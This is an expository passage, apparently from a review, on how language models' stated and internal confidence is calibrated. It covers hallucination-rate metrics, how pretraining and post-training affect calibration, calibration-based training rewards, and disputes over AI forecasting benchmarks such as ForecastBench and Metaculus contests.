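Miao and Ungar therefore also compared the average difference in activations between cases of high and low stated confidence with the average difference between cases of high and low accuracy. When the model rated its chances without solving the problem, the cosine between these two directions reached +0.26. When it solved the problem and stated its confidence in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so changes in activations that went with higher confidence tended to go with lower accuracy.

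Adding a multiple of the confidence direction to the activations also changed the stated number directly. For mathematics problems, this moved Mistral-7B's average confidence from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%, depending on the multiple. When the model was solving the problem in the same reply, however, stronger changes also made its answers less accurate. The final method first estimates accuracy from the activations, then shifts the stated confidence to match in a separate step. This reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

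Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the information but fail to express it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) takes the same view and reports that the spread of a model's token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than verbalized confidence does. The detailed measurements of angles come from one small base model, so the gap may differ in the largest commercial models. Users of those models couldn't apply the remedy, because it requires access to the activations.

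### Guessing or declining to answer

For many users, what matters is whether a model admits that it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partly right answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}.$$

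This rate excludes the questions that a model answered correctly and shows how often the model gave a wrong answer to the rest.

In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis also gives a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Readers can use the two figures to work out roughly how many of every 100 questions a model got right and how many it got wrong.

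| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |

Opus 5.5 answered the most questions correctly of these three models, but it gave about eight times as many wrong answers as Argon. Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

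The hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't involve any probabilities. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, with a confidence of 90% on 50 questions and 30% on another 50. If it answers everything, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and its hallucination rate is 100%. If it declines whenever its confidence is below 50%, it gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and the rate falls to 9% (5 of the 55 questions it didn't answer correctly). The rate falls only because the model guesses less often, since its knowledge and calibration are the same in both cases.

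A low rate doesn't guarantee good calibration either. A model could decline every doubtful question and still state 60% confidence in answers that are right 95% of the time. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8%.

How a test awards points affects which policy looks better. In the example, answering everything gives a higher accuracy than the cautious policy (60% compared with 45%) but a lower net score (20 compared with 40). When a wrong answer loses one point, answering raises the expected net score only if the chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer lost three points, the threshold would be 75%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites an argument by Adam Kalai and co-authors that most tests reward guessing, because they give "I don't know" the same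 zero as a wrong answer.

Hallucination rates from different sources can be meaningfully compared only if they use the same definition and similar questions. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra that the page first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the figures were its best estimates. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 50% for the same model.

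Even perfect calibration would not eliminate hallucination. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* cites a proof by Kalai and Santosh Vempala that, under certain assumptions, a model with calibrated token probabilities must assign some probability to false statements. It will sometimes write them unless something else, such as a rule for declining to answer, prevents it.

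### Which long answers are correct?

Every calibration measure requires a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. Even short answers can be graded wrongly, because a strict grader may reject "Paris, France" when the official answer is "Paris". Kim and Kang found that the choice of grading rule could change whether token probability or verbalized confidence looked better.

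It may be unclear what "correct" means for a long answer. Suppose a model writes a short biography with 20 factual claims, 18 of them true. A grader who requires every claim to be true will mark it wrong, while one who wants a generally reliable account may mark it right. The confidence the model should report also depends on which standard is used. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is only $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

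The other ways of measuring confidence also work poorly for long answers. Two long biographies rarely have the same meaning, so semantic confidence in the whole text would be close to zero. The probability of one exact text is tiny, and the geometric mean of its token probabilities mostly measures how predictable the prose is.

One approach is to split the answer into claims and give each its own confidence and verdict. In the biography, a confidence of 90% for every claim would then be well calibrated. But claims often depend on each other. If the model has confused two people with the same name, most of the claims may be wrong. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) lists this dependence as an unsolved problem. Its own claim-by-claim method was not always better calibrated than the alternatives. With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA,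 where answers are short, its ECE was 0.200, compared with 0.046 for a simple baseline.

### What developers report

Developers could already publish calibration figures for tests with clear answers, since they grade the answers and would need only to record a confidence for each. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* examined the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3. All gave results on dozens of tests of ability and safety, but none gave a calibration figure. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included one, showing how post-training affected calibration.

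The review is illustrative, not exhaustive, and says it may have missed isolated cases. Its coverage ends before GPT-6 and Gemini 4. It proposes that every published test result include a calibration score and that peer reviewers treat a missing score as a flaw.

A developer who reported a single score would still need to describe how they obtained it. Kim and Kang offer a checklist for such descriptions, because their results changed with the prompt, the grading rule and the way they combined token probabilities. The choice of confidence measure also matters. Most users see only a model's text, and they couldn't use a good score for its token probabilities to judge whether a "90%" in that text is reliable.

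## How training changes a language model's calibration

Training a language model has two main stages. The first produces a base model, which learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In the second, called post-training, developers use examples, people's preferences or other rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. Base models are often well calibrated, but post-training often makes them overconfident.

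### Why predicting text produces calibration

In the first stage of training, the penalty for each token in the text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. This is the logarithmic score, which is proper, so a model gets the lowest average penalty by giving every possible next token its true probability.

No model reaches this ideal, but a model can be calibrated without reaching it, as long as it has no errors that a simple correction would remove. Suppose a model often gives its favourite next token a probability of 70%, but that token comes next only 60% of the time. Lowering the 70% to 60%, and raising the other tokens in proportion, would reduce the average penalty on those occasions by

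$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023.$$

Training works by finding changes that lower the penalty, so it should find one this simple.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this argument for whole texts. It considers multiplying the probability of every text above a certain threshold by a number $s$, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. At $s = 1$, the slope of the training loss with respect to $s$ is the model's total probability for the texts above the threshold minus their share of the training text. If the two differ, a slightly larger or smaller $s$ would lower the loss. Equality between the two is a weak form of calibration, because it compares the totals at only one threshold between likely and unlikely texts.

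The same reasoning suggests why the image classifiers of 2017 were overconfident even though their training loss was also proper. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop training before it rises. Developers of classifiers often keep training as long as accuracy on new images improves, even if the loss on those images rises.

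### From tokens to meanings

A calibrated next-token probability is enough for a multiple-choice question, where the answer is a single letter. It is less useful when a model can word the same answer in different ways, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why a base model's semantic confidence (the share of its sampled answers that have the most common meaning) can also be calibrated, even though the training loss does not refer to meaning.

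They prove that a model's semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction based on that confidence would lower its loss. For example, suppose 70% of a model's replies to each of many questions have the same meaning, but that answer is right for only 60% of those questions. The correction would multiply the probability of every reply with that meaning by 6/7 and the probability of every other reply by 4/3.

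A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start making this correction with the first token. If the most common answer is Paris, the right factor for each first token depends on where it leads:

| First token | Chance that the reply will mean "Paris" | Factor for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 100% | 6/7 |
| "It's" | 70% | $0.7 \times \tfrac{6}{7} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{4}{3} = 1$ |
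| "Lyon" | 0% | 4/3 |

The network can apply these factors only if it can estimate, before writing anything, how likely each beginning is to end in "Paris". This estimate doesn't require information about which answer is right. The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can predict its own answers.

Only the link between calibration and the loss has a full proof. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training removes every error that is easy to correct, and have partial results about which corrections are easy. The case for the theory therefore depends heavily on whether its predictions hold.

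### Testing three predictions

The theory makes three predictions:

- Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly.
- Post-training with preferences or rewards can break this, because those objectives are not proper scoring rules.
- Step-by-step reasoning can also break it, because a model often can't predict its final answer to a hard problem before working through it.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations, using models with about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, and sampled 50 replies to each question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, and more accurate models were not better calibrated.

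Many post-trained models were overconfident. The clearest comparison used three versions of the same model, Mistral-7B. The base version was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained further to imitate example conversations, using the same logarithmic loss as the base version. A third version, also trained with direct preference optimization (training on pairs of replies to favour the one people prefer), was much worse calibrated. This suggests that poor calibration comes from the training objective and not from turning a model into an assistant as such.

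Reasoning made base models underconfident on the mathematics problems. If a model reasons its way to the same answer in 30 of 50 attempts, its semantic confidence in that answer is 60%. But the most common answer was almost always right, so 60% was far too low. This result depends on judging the most common answer rather than a single attempt. Someone who asked such a model once would get the right answer about 60% of the time, so 60% would be about right for them.

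To test the proposed mechanism more directly, the researchers also added a small set of trainable weights to base models from the Qwen2.5 family and trained the weights to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would give each answer. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated, as the theory implies.

The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text. A base model may be miscalibrated on questions about common misconceptions, for example, because its training text often repeats the wrong answer. The theory also doesn't cover the confidence a model states in words.

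### How post-training makes models overconfident

In an early and much-cited example, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's probabilities for the options A to D on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but the post-trained model's did not. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, reprint the report's two calibration diagrams and note that post-training also reduced the rate of false statements.

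A simple calculation shows how a reward for right answers can cause overconfidence. Suppose that, on questions of a certain kind, a model's best information gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. The logarithmic loss is lowest if the model writes A 60% of the time. But if it gets 1 point for a right answer and writes A a fraction $x$ of the time, its expected reward is

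$$0.6x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.4 + 0.2x,$$

which is highest at $x = 1$. Training then pushes the model to write A every time. Its accuracy on these questions rises from 52% to 60%, but its semantic confidence rises from 60% to 100%.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured Qwen3-8B's confidence while training it on mathematics problems with checkable answers. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, its average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98% and varied less between answers. Ordinary ECE can fall simply because a model gets more answers right, so they tracked an error measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The competition has only 30 problems a year, so the rise in confidence is better established than the exact rise in error.

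Another experiment shows that ordinary ECE can be misleading here, because it can fall even when a model's stated confidence is uninformative. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on questions about supplied paragraphs, rewarding only right answers. The model's accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. After training, its error rate, ECE and Brier score were all 0.37, as they would be if it claimed 100% confidence every time. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On six other sets of questions, its accuracy hardly changed and its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

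The reward did not depend on stated confidence, so it did not discourage the model from claiming certainty. However, Damani and colleagues cite earlier work by Katherine Tian and co-authors, who found that the stated confidence of models trained on human preferences was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers also encourage guessing through the tests they use to compare models. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined graded answers this way.

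They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and taking off $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points, and 90% means 9 points. (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

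Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses on those 40, it gets about 70 right and 30 wrong in total.

| Scoring | Declines the other 40 | Guesses the other 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60 | 70 |
| Threshold 50%, penalty 1 | 60 | 40 |
| Threshold 75%, penalty 3 | 60 | −20 |

Stating the threshold matters because a model can then adjust its behaviour to it. Otherwise, one developer might train for a mild penalty and another for a severe one, and the ranking of their models would depend on a choice the test's designers never disclosed.

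The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of current models' guessing comes from these tests. The low hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis measured for the Gemini 4 models suggest that developers can reduce guessing even while most tests reward it. Neither the proposed scoring nor the hallucination rate checks the probabilities that a model states.

### Must a calibrated model state falsehoods?

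Kalai and Vempala proved that, under certain conditions, a calibrated base model must make false statements at a rate close to the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. Their examples are facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as who ate what for lunch.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of this kind, 500 of which appear only once. One of the 1,000 picked at random has a 50% chance of not appearing among the other 999. The next statement from the same source therefore has about a 50% chance of being new. This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

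A model that matches the source must give about half of its probability to new statements. But it can't tell which new statements are true, and there are far more false ones, so almost all of this half goes to falsehoods. In general,

$$\text{rate of false statements} \;\ge\; \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \text{small terms}.$$

The small terms shrink as the training text grows and as the number of possible falsehoods per fact increases.

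The theorem calls a model calibrated if, for each group of statements to which the model gives the same probability, its total probability for the group equals how often the source makes those statements. This definition concerns how often people write something, whereas ordinary calibration concerns how often an answer is right. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent an assistant from stating accurate confidence in its answers or declining to answer.

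The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document has at most one such fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala argue that errors and unfamiliar prompts would tend to make real models worse, so these assumptions don't weaken the conclusion much. The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is more restrictive. It fails for arithmetic, for example, because a model can learn the rules. The theorem also doesn't explain why models invent article titles, since most real titles appear many times in the training text.

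Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether calibration is the real cause of false statements. They measure how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training text, which they call innovation. Under similar assumptions, they show that a model can make false statements only if it innovates, and that a model that innovates will almost certainly make some, whether or not it is calibrated. They also stress that the framework counts a statement as true only if it could appear in the source. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that would never appear there counts as a hallucination.

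Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to cover prompts and "I don't know" replies. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid falsehoods by repeating only its training text, or by always saying "I don't know", but it would then predict new text poorly. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, because an assistant could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, use a calculator for sums and decline everything else.

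Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on data they controlled. They trained very simple models, which choose each word using only the previous one, on facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to 50%. The rate of false statements rose only half as fast because the models also became less calibrated, which the theorem allows for.

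They then made models less calibrated on purpose by repeating some training examples. In language models trained on short biographies, repeating as little as 5% of the examples reduced false statements by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The reduction was statistically clear in six of eight settings. This result supports the idea that reducing this kind of calibration can reduce a model's false statements, although it is unclear how well the method would work on ordinary text with many kinds of facts.

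### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also include calibration in the reward. Damani and colleagues had a model reason about a question, give an answer, and then state its confidence $q$ that the answer was right. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward was

$$c - (q - c)^2.$$

They call this method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

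$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = p^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

For any given answer, the model does best by stating $q = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.64, and one with a 50% chance has an expected reward of 0.25.

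Other combinations can go wrong. The table compares two answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and one that is certain to be wrong. The model states the true chance in both cases.

| Reward | 60% answer, stating 60% | Certainly wrong answer, stating 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | −0.24 | 0 |
| Correctness and squared error (RLCR) | 0.36 | 0 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | −0.07 | 0 |

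If the reward depends only on the squared error, a model can get a perfect reward by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Adding 1 point for a right answer fixes this, because the squared error never exceeds 1 point. The same bonus doesn't work with the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues show that other bounded proper scores also work if the reward for a right answer is large enough.

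They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The last three columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
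| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task and lost less than a percentage point of accuracy. Its AUROC also improved, so the model did more than shift its average confidence to match its accuracy. The separate confidence model was almost as well calibrated on HotpotQA, but requires running a second large model.

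The reward improved calibration more than having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip this analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When they asked the model rewarded only for correct answers to include the analysis, its ECE fell slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Does accuracy suffer?

Under RLCR's theorem, the best possible model doesn't have to trade accuracy for calibration. Ma and colleagues argue that such a trade-off can still arise during training. Suppose some of a model's replies state 95% confidence and are right 80% of the time, while others state 50% confidence and are right 40% of the time. The model could reduce its average overconfidence by writing the first kind of reply less often, but this would also make it less accurate. Lowering the two stated confidences would be better, but a single reward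 for the whole reply doesn't indicate which part of the reply to change.

Their method therefore rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the stated confidence only for calibration. It also compares the confidence partly with how often the model got the same question right in several attempts. If the model was right in five of eight, 62.5% is a less noisy target than the 0 or 1 from a single attempt. On five sets of mathematics problems, this reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128. Its accuracy was the same as with ordinary training on right answers and 4.3% higher than with RLCR.

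*CALIBER* proposes asking for confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates how likely it is to solve the problem, and the target is its success rate over several attempts. After answering, it estimates whether that particular answer is right, and the target is 1 or 0. The study trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using the same procedure for each method:

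| Training | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Accuracy, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B | Accuracy, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 83.3% |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6% |
| Mixed target | 0.059 | 0.780 | 78.9% | 0.027 | 0.811 | 81.7% |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7% |

CALIBER was less accurate than training on right answers alone, by 0.9 points for the smaller model and 1.6 points for the larger one. With 1,000 test questions, differences of this size could be partly due to chance. The larger model was about equally well calibrated with all three calibration rewards, so asking twice brought little benefit on familiar problems. The researchers also used these test questions to choose which stage of training to report, which probably makes all the calibration figures look somewhat too good.

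The "mixed target" method uses Ma and colleagues' combined target but applies one total reward to the whole reply, so the comparison doesn't test their main idea of rewarding the answer and the confidence separately.

### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

A temperature fitted to questions on one subject may be wrong for another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead train the model to spread its probabilities more widely while still learning the right answers. In tests on four models trained on human preferences, this worked especially well on new subjects. But the method assumes the model is overconfident, so it could make an underconfident model's calibration worse.

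The calibration gains from these rewards partly carry over to new tasks. RLCR's ECE there was 0.21, less than half the ECE from rewarding only correct answers, but seven times as high as on HotpotQA. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues showed the model 500 examples of written analysis of uncertainty, then trained it on mathematics problems. This gave the best calibration on new tasks, with an ECE of 0.18, but accuracy on those tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples.

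*CALIBER* tested its models, trained only on mathematics, on difficult science questions (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA). These are the ECEs for the larger model:

| Training | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| RLCR | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| Mixed target | 0.100 | 0.119 | 0.374 |
| CALIBER | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

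Matching each confidence to the right target seems to help on new tasks, since swapping the two targets raised ECE on all three sets of questions for both sizes of model. Accuracy was a bigger problem on these questions than on the mathematics problems. On GPQA, the larger model got 59.9% right after training on right answers alone, 58.0% with CALIBER and 42.8% with RLCR.

The models remained far too confident on SimpleQA. After training on right answers alone, the larger model answered about 5% of the questions correctly while stating almost complete confidence. With CALIBER, its average confidence was still about 45%.

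## Language models as forecasters of real events

A language model may answer a quiz question correctly because the answer was in its training text, but it can't have memorized whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month. In a live test, researchers ask a model for the probabilities of such events and score them after the outcomes are known. The results can take months, and by then the developers may have replaced the model.

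### Leaks in tests on past events

To save time, researchers often run backtests, which ask a model to forecast past events that occurred after its training data ended. The answers can still leak to the model in several ways.

One problem is a wrong cutoff date. Li and colleagues treated events resolved after 30 June 2025 as new to all the Claude models in their Polymarket study, but they list January 2026 as the training cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its training data could therefore have included the outcomes of about 480 of the 1,152 "new" events it forecast. This seems to have helped it little, since its Brier score of 0.189 was similar to those of the other Claude models.

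Web searches can also leak answers, for example when someone has updated an old page after the event. Kevin Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes BLF, a system in which a language model searches the web step by step before giving a probability. In his backtests, Murphy limited the searches and data tools by date, had a model check the results for leaks, and blocked sites that would reveal the outcomes. An audit put the remaining leakage at 1.5%.

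He also let the system search without date limits to see how it would do with later information. On prediction-market questions, this raised its score by about 7 points out of 100 compared with a version that saw the same market prices. BLF beat Cassi, a leading rival, by only about 3 points on such questions, so a serious leak of later information could easily change a ranking.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. In 2026, the question "Will this happen by 2030?" can be resolved only if the event has already happened. If a tester keeps only resolved questions of this kind, every answer will be "yes".

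Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, checked whether answers leaked through a date filter on news. She gave 12 models news summaries and 464 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. For 334 questions she collected the news afterwards with the filter, and for the other 130 she collected it on the day each question opened. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135 on the first set and 0.138 on the second, which is no sign of a leak.

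### ForecastBench

ForecastBench avoids these problems by using questions about the future. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are "market questions" from Metaculus and other forecasting platforms. For these, forecasters see the platform's probability, or price, from ten days before their forecasts are due.

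Forecasters answer different questions at different times, so ForecastBench adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. Dominus (2026) explains the adjustment for market questions in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the published code and data. A question's difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If the price is 80% and the event happens, the difficulty is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. A forecaster who said 90% has a squared error of 0.01, so their adjusted score is $0.01 - 0.04 = -0.03$. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market.

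The leaderboard then adds the average difficulty of all market questions to the forecaster's average adjusted score and converts the result to a Brier Index:

$$100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{adjusted Brier score}}\right).$$

A higher index is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores about 50. For example, the superforecasters' average adjusted score on market questions is $-0.0173$. Adding the average difficulty in August 2026, which was 0.0769, gives 0.0596, so their index was $100 \times (1 - \sqrt{0.0596}) = 75.6$.

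In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on the test (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Cassi AI's system ranked first overall and was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models.

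The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't show that the accuracy is equal. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

### The dispute over parity

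The superforecasters' results come from 39 people who gave forecasts in a single round in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human results are not updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. *Not So Fast* also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally work in teams and make updates. The Good Judgment Project's experiments support this objection, since they found that teams were more accurate.

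The institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, and it announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In the institute's earlier simulations, difficulty-adjusted rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true rankings, compared with 0.64 for rankings based on ordinary Brier scores. Good Judgment argues that the results of a single new round would also become outdated, and wants a continuing contest with regular updates and questions from real decision-makers.

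The adjustment could be unfair if some forecasters gain more on questions where the market is uncertain. Dominus found that the average entry did gain more on these questions, but correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their adjusted score only from $-0.0173$ to $-0.0179$. A bigger weakness is that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, and these count for half of their overall score.

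Another objection is that if enough systems enter, one will beat the superforecasters by luck. If 50 systems each had a 2.5% chance of a lucky result, the chance that at least one would get lucky is about 72%. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters raised this point in a survey. The institute warns that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and it waits 50 days before adding a system to the main leaderboard. Luck is also a less likely explanation when systems from three developers come close to the same mark.

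The sharpest objection is that systems may just copy the market prices they see. The institute had reported earlier that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus calculated what copying would score on market questions in August 2026:

| Forecasts on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Institute's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| Institute's own baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
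| Exact copy of the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. When tested on their own, they beat the price with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Singling them out is reasonable because both were already central to the dispute.

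Copying alone therefore doesn't explain Cassi's result. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. So the comparison on market questions mostly measures how much each side improves on a price, rather than how well it would forecast without one. The institute had already disclosed that the best models used these prices, and it publishes a separate leaderboard without them. It told Dominus that the price on the due date is a fair standard for the main leaderboard because the systems on it can use search and other tools.

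Good Judgment also complains that some market questions resemble dataset questions. Its examples are whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. A system that can quickly look up statistics has an advantage on such questions, so parity may not extend to political crises with little data.

Finally, readers can't compare published index values from different months. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and adjusted score stayed the same. The newer questions were harder, which raised the average difficulty that the leaderboard adds to everyone's score.

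### Contests against professionals

Metaculus collects new human forecasts each time it compares people with AI systems, which it calls bots. Its professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answer a random sample of the bots' questions. Neither side can see the other's forecasts, so the bots can't copy the professionals. Metaculus then forms a team of the ten bots that scored best on the remaining questions, so that luck on the shared questions doesn't affect which bots are chosen.

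For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bot team's probability for the actual outcome}}{\text{professionals' probability for the actual outcome}}.$$

A negative score means the professionals did better. The table combines figures from Metaculus with the latest ones from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
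|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval is an estimate from the reported p-value of 0.935. In mid-2025, a typical gap was equivalent to the bots giving 49% to an outcome that the professionals gave 60%. In summer 2026, it was equivalent to the bots giving that outcome 59.8%. The bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and 2026, but the latest result is consistent with either side leading by several points. The change from spring to summer could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

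Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In summer 2026, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in August in the Metaculus Cup, a more open contest. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best people.

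### Accurate forecasts may still be miscalibrated

The July announcement about ForecastBench and Metaculus's report on spring 2026 give accuracy scores but no calibration figures. Accuracy scores depend on both calibration and resolution, so the apparent parity doesn't show that events to which a leading system assigns a 90% probability happen 90% of the time. ForecastBench publishes its forecasts, so anyone could calculate their calibration.

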